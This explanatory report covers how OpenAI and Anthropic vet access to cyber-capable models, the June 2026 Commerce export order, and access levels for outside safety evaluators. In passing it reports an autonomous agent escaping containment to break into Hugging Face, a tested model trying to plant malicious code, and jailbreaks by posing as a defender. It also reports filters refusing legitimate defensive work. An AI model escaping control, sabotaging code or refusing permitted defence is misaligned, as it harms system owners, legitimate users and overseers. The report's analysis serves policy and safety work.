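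The reduced-refusal setting is off by default, even for approved users. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, users can turn it on with a switch. Researchers can therefore keep the standard safeguards for ordinary work, and an agent that goes wrong during a routine task is less likely to have the permissive setting available.

Blue's coverage has not kept up with OpenAI's newest models. In August it covered GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's main general-purpose model. By the end of November, an individual with Blue could use GPT-6.2 Astra but got the same refusals as everyone else. OpenAI had said in mid-November that it was working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

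### How an individual qualifies

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and live in a region where OpenAI offers the programme. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which requires two secure ways of signing in. For Daybreak, at least one of these must be a physical security key, a small device that stores a login secret and prevents anyone from copying it. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. OpenAI announced the key requirement when it launched the tiers, and existing users had until 1 October to comply.

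Only then can the applicant start the identity check. In April this involved a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI then reviews the application, considering the proposed use, the risk and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last factor is hard to reconcile with the objective criteria OpenAI promised in April. It isn't clear how much it matters if an applicant, such as a student, lacks the published discoveries that a well-known researcher can cite.

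Successful applicants must use Daybreak only for lawful, authorised security work, on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. An identity check can't confirm that they have this permission, but it makes a ban harder to evade.

The hardware key protects against the theft of an approved user's account. It's a sensible use of a cheap device because a criminal who can't pass the identity check might otherwise steal the password of someone who has. But the key can't stop approved users from misusing their own accounts or running requests for somebody else.

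Users must keep meeting the requirements after approval. A user who turns off Advanced Account Security or removes their only qualifying key can lose access and have to go through the identity check again, with no guarantee of passing. If someone fails the check, OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or explain what caused it.

### How an organisation qualifies

Anyone at a company can start an application, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, Persona then emails the company's contact to verify the business. OpenAI separately checks the company's eligibility and suitability, then decides whether it can have Blue, Red or both.

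An approved company controls which of its staff and software get the reduced refusals. In ChatGPT and Codex, a workspace owner assigns access to particular users or groups. For the API, an owner has to turn it on for a named project other than the default. This separates security work from the company's other traffic, so a customer-service chatbot on the same account doesn't become more likely to write exploits.

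Red also requires single sign-on, so the company controls employees' logins centrally and can close a departing employee's account in one place. GPT-6 Cyber adds two conditions for API users. One is that, by default, requests must come from network addresses the company has registered, so a stolen API key shouldn't work from a criminal's own computer.

The other condition applies to customers with Zero Data Retention, an arrangement under which OpenAI doesn't keep their requests. Banks and security firms have good reasons to want this, because a list of their unpatched flaws would be valuable to an attacker. But it makes misuse harder to investigate. OpenAI warned in April that access to permissive models might come with limits on such arrangements. API projects that use GPT-6 Cyber without retention now generally need an additional system called Private Safety Processing.

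As with GPT-Rosalind, the customer decides which of its employees get access, so OpenAI's approval is only as good as the customer's internal controls.

### Companies may use it but not resell it

Access to Daybreak doesn't depend on whether the work is academic or commercial. A bank can use it to look for flaws in its own payment system, which may save the bank a lot of money. The bank can also examine a supplier's system with the supplier's explicit authorisation. But it can't resell its access or put the model inside an app for its customers, even if the app is meant to protect them.

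The rules are less clear for security consultancies. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have permission, which is how most consultants work. But its onboarding guide limits ordinary access to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". A consultancy that tests a hospital's network for a fee therefore probably can't rely on its own Daybreak approval, even with a signed agreement from the hospital.

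OpenAI launched a separate Partner Program in June so that vetted cybersecurity companies could use its models to help secure their customers' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). Ticong (2026) reports in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models* that, by August, approved providers could use the models in managed services, where a security firm runs part of a client's defences.

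As with GPT-Rosalind, the ban on resale keeps out people OpenAI hasn't checked. It may also protect OpenAI's business, since the company sells its own security products.

### What independent researchers lose

In August, OpenAI said both Blue and Red were available to approved individuals. By the end of November, individuals could no longer apply for Red. OpenAI says some may have access as an exception, but there's no way to request one. This differs sharply from the approach suggested by Matin's remark about winners and losers.

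An independent researcher can still do a lot with Blue, such as analysing malware, reviewing code or checking whether a patch works. But many independent researchers specialise in finding new flaws and proving that an attacker could exploit them. Blue made hardly any difference on similar work in OpenAI's August test. Software companies often won't treat a report as urgent without proof that the flaw can be exploited. A researcher at a large security firm can get GPT-5.6 Cyber for the same task, even if the independent researcher is better at it.

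There are reasonable arguments for limiting Red to organisations. An organisation can supervise its staff, keep its own logs and sign an enforceable contract. It also usually has more to lose than one person. Red completes 95% of advanced requests, so OpenAI may not want to rely on a passport and a hardware key.

But an organisation's approval can also cover inexperienced people whom OpenAI has never examined individually, and working independently isn't a sign of bad intentions. An independent researcher could register a one-person company and apply through it, but the company would need to pass the business check and set up single sign-on for its only employee. This would add paperwork without telling OpenAI much about whether the researcher is trustworthy.

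A better option would be to let individuals apply for Red for a particular project. A software company that pays outsiders to report flaws could confirm that it has authorised the applicant to test a named product. OpenAI could then give access for a few weeks and check the logs against the product named in the application. This would take some staff time, but probably far fewer people need it than apply for Blue.

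### Revoked accounts and refused work

On 19 August, nine days after the tiers launched, people began to report that their Blue access had disappeared. Some posted in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a discussion on OpenAI's community forum. One had passed verification on 11 August, and another had been in the programme for more than a month. They said that they had received no warning and that the verification page now treated them as new applicants.

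OpenAI's staff replied that a technical issue had affected a limited number of users, who would have to verify themselves again. Some users couldn't start the process, and others reported that it locked them out after three attempts. One said that support had confirmed the original error but wouldn't restore the earlier approval, because the new check had returned a "definitive eligibility result".

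OpenAI later apologised on its help page, writing "This was our error". It said it had corrected an issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. The faulty process may have approved some people who shouldn't have passed, which would explain why they failed the second time. Alternatively, the second check may have been faulty. The forum posts don't show which explanation is right, and people who reverified without trouble had little reason to post.

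Either way, a researcher in the middle of an investigation could lose the model overnight, with nobody to appeal to. OpenAI was right to remove accounts if it no longer knew who was behind them. But it could have given users a few days' notice, at least where there was no sign of misuse, and had a person review those who had passed before and then failed.

Other professionals complained that approval didn't help enough. Rob Hamilton, chief executive of AnchorWatch, which insures bitcoin holdings, had completed OpenAI's identity check months earlier. Bitcoin Magazine's *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns* reported that OpenAI's system still blocked him from analysing code further after he had responsibly reported a problem with it. The magazine also reported that other bitcoin developers were turning to Chinese models for defensive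 work.

In the best-known case, an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology escaped containment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face wanted to analyse data from the attack, but leading American models refused because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, according to ChinaTechNews' *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026). Anthropic's restrictions caused similar frustration. At the time, its Fable 5 model passed cybersecurity questions to an older model.

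Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, argued afterwards that all defenders need powerful models without restrictions, "not just a few selected ones". This goes too far if it means removing refusals for everyone, since attackers would benefit too. ChinaTechNews points out that attackers in recent breaches tricked models into helping by pretending to do defensive work. But the case does show a practical weakness in vetting, because a company that discovers a break-in needs help within hours and can't wait for a business check. Companies that might need Daybreak in an emergency should apply beforehand, and OpenAI should have a fast temporary route for those that didn't.

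OpenAI accepts that its safeguards block some legitimate work, and the Blue and Red tiers are meant to reduce the problem. It also warns that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks, both from people who misuse them and from models that act against their users' wishes. An agent willing to attack a test network can do more damage if it operates outside that network, even when its user is honest. This is a good reason to keep monitoring all approved users, including large security companies.

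### Screening 10,000 applicants

Even an accurate check would turn away far more honest applicants than malicious ones, because so few applicants are malicious. If 10 of 10,000 applicants were malicious, a check that stopped 90% of them and wrongly refused 5% of the honest applicants would turn away 9 malicious people and about 500 honest ones. These numbers are illustrative, and OpenAI doesn't publish the real ones.

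| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 9 | About 500 | About 509 |
| Approved | 1 | About 9,490 | About 9,491 |

The screening admits one malicious applicant and refuses about 500 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of the people refused are malicious, so a refusal is very weak evidence that someone is dangerous. Developers that warned each other about rejected applicants would need stronger evidence than a refusal, such as a forged passport.

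The check refuses about 55 honest people for every malicious one it stops, but it is still worthwhile if one attacker could do enough harm. Someone who uses a permissive model to shut down a hospital could easily cause more harm than 55 researchers suffer from having to use an ordinary model. The case for the check is weaker if the attacker can get similar help elsewhere.

Making the check stricter can quickly stop being worthwhile. Suppose a stricter check stops 99% of malicious applicants but refuses 20% of honest ones. On average, it admits 0.1 malicious applicants instead of one, but it turns away about 2,000 honest people instead of 500. That is more than 1,600 extra refusals of honest people for each additional malicious applicant stopped.

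If a malicious applicant has an independent 10% chance of getting in on each attempt, allowing three attempts raises the overall chance to about 27%, so two or three of the 10 would succeed. Retries would help honest applicants greatly if their failures were random, for example because of a blurred photo. But an honest applicant whose documents Persona can't read will probably fail every time, while a criminal may be able to try another stolen identity. Human review would help that honest applicant more than another automated attempt.

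The check may also stop fewer than the assumed 90% of malicious applicants. An identity check is good at catching people who use false names, but a criminal with a clean record and a real passport can pass it. OpenAI has to catch that person later by monitoring what they ask the model to do. A somewhat more lenient check with good monitoring could therefore be safer than a strict check with little monitoring, and would refuse fewer honest people.

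### How much time the checks buy

Vetting users can keep attackers from using a permissive model only until they can download an equally capable one. In October 2026, Barry estimated how long that takes in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI. GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, scored about the same as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

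Other estimates are similar or slightly shorter. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GPT-5.6-Cyber came out in August, so if Epoch's estimate holds, people will be able to download a comparable model by about February or March 2027.

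The gap can be smaller on particular tasks. CyberGym tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws. An updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% in June, and GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in August, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Each developer reported its own model's score, and one benchmark is weak evidence of how well a model could carry out a whole attack. But on a harder test of developing exploits, GLM-5.3 trailed only two of the models Z.ai compared it with.

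An open model also has no host to enforce refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same techniques failed on Claude models with safeguards, though a more determined attacker might do better. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai.

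Six months is long enough to be useful, because defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have a similar tool. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system. But the fixes also have to reach users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to click once for the attack to work.

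A published fix can help attackers during the days or weeks before people install it. OpenAI's vetted users could temporarily increase this risk if they find hundreds of flaws at once and software makers can't distribute the updates quickly. The head start vetted users get helps most with software that updates itself and least with old hospital equipment or industrial machines, which may never get the fix.

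Honest people who are refused by vetting face the same delay as attackers. A researcher who can't get Red and uses GLM-5.3 instead has roughly the same tool as an attacker, while approved companies have a better one. That may be acceptable for a few months, when a new model gives its users a real advantage, but it's much harder to justify once anyone can download an equivalent.

OpenAI could therefore let the restrictions on each model expire. It already reduces refusals for Blue users on older general-purpose models, but only for Red users on newer ones. It hasn't published a rule for when Blue users get reduced refusals on a newer model. It could give verified individuals this access once independent tests show that a freely downloadable model matches OpenAI's. Attackers would gain little from this, and independent researchers would no longer have to choose between a model that refuses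 their requests and a Chinese one.

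## Anthropic's Mythos models, from chosen partners to government approval

Anthropic began with a much smaller group than OpenAI and chose most of its members without inviting applications. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had no plans to offer the model to the public and instead gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing. By the end of June the US government was approving users of the next Mythos model, and it still helps review applications for the least restricted access.

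### Partners with widely used software

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, which supports free software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software.

Anthropic wanted partners whose systems make up a large part of what attackers around the world can target. A flaw in a browser or an operating system exposes everyone who uses it, so a few dozen well-chosen partners could protect a lot of people. But Anthropic published no threshold for choosing them, so a software company it hadn't invited couldn't tell how close it had come to qualifying.

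Partners could search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs without the source, secure the devices on their networks and run simulated attacks on their systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and set a price for use beyond that. These terms were compatible with making money, since JPMorganChase could protect its own payment systems and CrowdStrike sells security.

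Volunteers who maintain free software could request access separately, through an existing programme called Claude for Open Source. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. But many maintainers were more likely to receive the model's findings than access to the model. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD, and people had to check and fix each one. By June, Anthropic considered this work the bottleneck.

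Academics fared worst, since Anthropic named no university among the partners and described no route for academic research. A professor who studies how models find flaws may understand the risks better than a bank, but doesn't run software that millions of people depend on. OpenAI and Meta had included academics among the first to get access to GPT-2 and LLaMA.

### Entry through a contractor

Two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. The group gained access with the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed where to find the model using leaked information about Anthropic's past practices. Bloomberg had seen screenshots and a live demonstration,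 and its source said that the group hadn't used the model for cybersecurity.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's systems. It had seen no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. The outcome doesn't appear to be public.

If Bloomberg's account is right, the group got in through a shared login, which Anthropic could cut off because it hosted the model. But a host has to notice a problem before it can act, and the group reportedly still had access two weeks later.

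The weak point was also outside the group Anthropic had carefully selected. Every contractor with a working login adds people who could share it, even if the official partners are trustworthy.

### Two hundred partners and a classified threshold

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 partner organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a clearer account of how it chose them. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and for most partners Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got the model.

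Anthropic declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check its choices against that standard. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the partners included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. There is a decent argument for secrecy, since criminals would learn from a public list whose logins were worth stealing. Anthropic could still have published how many partners it had in each sector and country.

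Anthropic planned to add safety testers and more maintainers of critical free software. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need tools this strong. Until then, its choice of who got access also affected competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that an advantage in cybersecurity used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, but now also comes from access to models. A small security company outside Glasswing had to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were both part of it.

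President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day of the expansion. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The developer and the government would then choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability.

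The order says that this part of it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, and that the order doesn't define a covered model. Agencies had until 1 August to settle the details.

### The letter of 12 June

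Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the executive order. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic set its filters to block many security requests that were probably harmless so that it could safely offer everything else the model could do. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

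Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

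Anthropic shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. An email address and a payment card don't show citizenship, and many requests come from other companies' software, whose users Anthropic never sees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that they too might have to find out which of their staff were foreign, because an internal tool or automated agent could be passing requests to a controlled model.

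The order followed a report that researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Bove (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors could do the same. An official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*.

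The government had a serious argument for acting quickly. The two models are the same underneath, so anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would have had roughly what Anthropic reserved for vetted partners. If officials believed someone was about to do that, waiting a month for a careful review would have been reckless.

Anthropic replied that nothing of the kind was about to happen. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and that the evidence it had seen involved abilities already available from other public models. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so recalling models over every narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process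 set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but the conclusion had some outside support. Spencer Fane reports that more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's AI testers later agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. The government has published very little evidence to the contrary.

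### Whether Commerce had the power

The letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets it tell a company that particular exports need a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

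Section 744.22 is a poor fit for an order that also covered Canadians and Norwegians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies. But it says nobody had used these grounds before to require a licence for every foreign person.

A more basic difficulty is that the order treated using a hosted model as receiving an export. BIS had said in three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely did not count as receiving an export. According to Mayer Brown, all three opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out.

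Commerce could answer that access to a model is as good as a transfer, because a foreign laboratory could ask the model an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the replies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds a problem with this answer. People can also, with effort, reverse-engineer compiled software into something like its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It's hard to see why the possibility of reconstruction should make access to a chatbot an export when it doesn't have that effect for ordinary software.

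The case for the order was probably stronger for the Anthropic engineers who handle the weights directly, since, according to the essay, access to weights likely counts as a release of technology. An order limited to those employees would have been much easier to defend, but it would not have affected the public's access to Fable 5.

Alan Rozenshtein was somewhat less critical of the government in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), calling the legal authority plausible and the facts murky. He wrote this on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter.

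Members of the House of Representatives wrote to the department on 18 June about the basis for the order, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies hadn't formally reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government withdrew the controls a week after the lawsuit began, so a court may never decide whether they were lawful.

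### Nationality against vetting

Accounts differ on whether the order covered U.S. permanent residents. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says it barred any non-U.S. national, which would include green card holders, but that article appeared before the letter was public. The *Harvard Law Review* essay draws on the published text and says the letter used the export regulations' definition, which excludes lawful permanent residents.

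The essay is the better guide, and its interpretation matches the usual deemed-export rule. A French professor with a green card was therefore probably allowed to use the models, while a French colleague on a work visa was not. The definition also covers organisations incorporated abroad. These distinctions made no practical difference in June because Americans had lost access too.

The nationality test was unrelated to the criteria Anthropic had already used to control access. Anthropic had selected Mythos users by how much damage an attack on their software could do and how well they could protect the model. For Fable 5, it had relied on filters that examine the request rather than the person making it. The table shows what each set of rules formally allowed without a licence.

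| User | Anthropic's rules, 9 June | Commerce's order, 12 June | After the exemption of 26 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| American whom nobody had vetted | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Fable 5 |
| Canadian on a work visa at a US company approved for Mythos 5 | Both models | Neither | Mythos 5 only |
| French engineer at a vetted European partner | Fable 5, and Mythos 5 if Anthropic had offered it | Neither | Neither |
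| Anthropic employee on a work visa | Both models | Neither | Mythos 5 only |

The order required a French hospital's security team to give up its account, while an American criminal could lawfully have kept one. It also applied to people who had been checking the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its launch, but its British staff would have needed a licence to test the repaired safeguards.

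Anthropic said its other models weren't affected. A European partner could apparently keep using Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release publicly, but could no longer use Fable 5, which it had built for general use.

The government may have used the fastest tool it had. Export law gives it power over foreigners' access, and no obvious law let it recall a model from Americans. That would explain the nationality test, but if so, we can't infer from the test who was likely to misuse the models. If the aim was to take Fable 5 away from everyone, the order worked only because Anthropic had no narrower way to comply.

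RUSI worries about the effect on US allies, who learned that they could lose access to a leading American model overnight. It expects this to strengthen the case for building national models and for relying on open ones, many of them Chinese. The US government can't switch off an open model, which may matter more to a hospital or a power company than a few months' difference in ability.

### Back by government list

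On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Bove reports that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The exemption largely replaced the nationality test that the government had imposed two weeks earlier, and a foreign engineer's access now depended on their employer.

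This was much closer to Anthropic's original approach, except that the partners now needed official approval and were all American. Mayer Brown points out that the exemption didn't mention Fable 5. For a few days, a foreign engineer at an approved company could therefore lawfully use the version with fewer safeguards but not Fable 5, which had more.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, including those on deemed exports. He referred to the bureau's evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 became available again to the approved American organisations, and Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including the foreign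 ones. The government evidently still had a say in who could use Mythos 5, even though a licence was no longer necessary.

According to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic committed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. According to Spencer Fane, the letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

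Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards. It trained a stricter filter for Fable 5. Anthropic admits that this filter flags harmless requests more often during routine coding, so the settlement slightly inconveniences ordinary programmers.

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request but without an order. Mayer Brown describes the arrangement without naming the company, and Spencer Fane identifies the model. OpenAI had shown the government beforehand what its models could do and told it which partners were taking part. It called the limited release a short-term step and expected to offer the models more widely within weeks. By August, a version of GPT-5.6 was its main general-purpose model.

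The executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing, and OpenAI received only a request. But the request came while a competitor's two newest models were offline under threat of prosecution. Spencer Fane argues that the Anthropic episode makes the voluntary framework coercive in practice. This is difficult to dispute, because a company could refuse a request but would have to guess at the consequences.

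### Criteria that nobody can see

RUSI accepts tiered access in principle, saying there are good reasons to vet experts and give them different versions of a model. Its complaint is about accountability, specifically who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what people can do if they are denied the access they want. RUSI argues that a phrase like "trusted partner" doesn't describe a level of access and may amount to a political label.

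RUSI contrasts the American order with the EU's AI Act, under which the AI Office can also demand access to general-purpose models. The AI Office's power comes from published law that a company can contest, while the American threshold is classified. RUSI also asks whether the government needs the full 30 days for its tests, or whether that was just what the parties could agree on. Without a common standard, each developer has to negotiate alone and is easier to pressure.

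Some secrecy is reasonable. If the government published its exact test, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which abilities worry American officials most. These risks justify hiding the test questions, but not how long a review may last, what makes a company a trusted partner, or how a rejected company can challenge the decision.

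Part of this criticism also applies to Anthropic. It asked the government for a transparent and fair process two months after choosing dozens of unnamed partners by criteria it had described only loosely. The comparison with the government has limits, because a company can't imprison anyone and the organisations Anthropic left out could use other models. But a security team that needed Mythos Preview in April had no way to apply for access or to appeal being left out.

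### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic has since created the Cyber Verification Program, which lets security professionals apply for models that block less of their work, much as OpenAI's Daybreak does. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes an earlier version, which had a single level of access and didn't include the Mythos models. Approved users could get help with dual-use tasks such as exploiting a flaw, but not with tasks that have almost no honest purpose, such as writing ransomware.

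In August Anthropic found a way to let more people benefit from Mythos 5 without vetting each of them. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can then steer the model. The company therefore put Mythos 5 inside its own code-scanning product and began working with security firms to put it inside theirs. A customer gets a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't ask the model to write an attack. This should suit a hospital that just wants its software fixed, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs to try things the product's designers didn't think of.

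Anthropic also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, compared with the $4 million it had donated in April.

The present version of the programme dates from 6 October and has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, to test them |
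| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Number of users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Time to a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | No target |

An individual applicant needs a paid plan, a government photo ID and a description of the work, and may have to take a live selfie. Independent researchers, free software maintainers and bug bounty hunters can qualify. Anthropic's product page for the current model, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, mentions only vetted organisations, but the programme's rules include that model in every tier.

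Defense Access eases the safeguards on Anthropic's newest Mythos model for individuals, while individuals with Daybreak Blue face the same refusals as the general public on OpenAI's newest models. Both companies reserve their most permissive access for organisations. A freelance bug hunter can use Mythos 5.2 to confirm that a flaw exists, but using it to develop exploits requires Red Team Access.

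Anthropic now publishes a specific list of the evidence it wants for Red Team Access. An established security firm needs just one item from a short list, such as a recognised testing accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm with none of these can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent client reference or redacted report. Genuine firms can therefore judge in advance whether they are likely to pass. Impostors can also read the list, but faking a year-old company with certified staff is fairly expensive.

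Universities fit the application categories less well. A university can apply as an organisation, and an academic can apply alone for Defense Access, which is more than Glasswing offered in April. But the evidence lists for Red Team Access are for companies' in-house testing teams, security firms and government teams. A university group that writes exploits to study defences matches none of these, so it would have to persuade Anthropic that it resembles one.

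Consultants need a second approval for each service they sell. Anthropic will consider services in which the firm's own staff operate the model and customers receive only finished, reviewed work. It can remove firms that serve customers without this approval. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access. New applicants must show that they are authorised to test critical systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic says that most infrastructure operators doing defensive work don't need Specialized Access. Yet it is moving its existing Glasswing partners into that tier. It chose them because their software is important, not because they test critical systems. These early partners seem to be keeping access that many of them couldn't easily get by applying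 today.

Commerce doesn't appear to have reimposed the June controls, but it reserved the right to. If it did, Anthropic might be no better prepared than before to separate its users by nationality. Fable 5 was for the general public, most of whom had no reason to go through a professional vetting programme. Even in that programme, the identity check accepts a driving licence, which usually doesn't show citizenship.

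## Outside testers who work with safeguards lowered

OpenAI and Anthropic let security professionals they have vetted use released models with fewer restrictions. Safety evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, often need more access than any customer gets. They may work with an early version of a model, switch off its safeguards and see some of the developer's internal information. Developers usually give this access to a few organisations they trust. One of these is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which found in July 2026 that a model it was testing had tried to plant malicious code in a real software project.

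### What evaluators need

If a public model refuses to write a working exploit, a tester learns that the safeguards held this time, but not whether the model could have written the exploit. That matters because somebody may later get past the safeguards or steal the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that limits on the number of requests can keep testers from running enough trials for reliable statistics. If testing starts only after release, the results come too late to affect the release decision.

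The paper defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level specifies how deeply a tester can examine the model and how much the developer discloses about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Example of a test | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal, such as a list of safety measures | Try to get past refusals by rewording requests | Someone could train an imitation on the answers |
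| AL2 (grey-box) | See some internal activity and train the model further | Substantial, such as how well the safety filters perform | Train the model on hazardous material to see whether hidden abilities emerge | Someone could work out the model's size and design |
| AL3 (white-box) | See all internal activity and control how further training works | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | Look for internal signs that the model is lying | Someone could reconstruct or steal the weights |

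AL1 may be enough for a minor update, while AL3 might suit a model far more capable than its predecessors. Even white-box testers don't necessarily need a copy of the weights, because they can work through an interface to the developer's servers or at the developer's offices.

Testers also need time. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But AISI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In that time, testers mostly have to reuse existing tests, so they may find only the obvious problems. The code also calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, and the three levels are meant to fill that gap.

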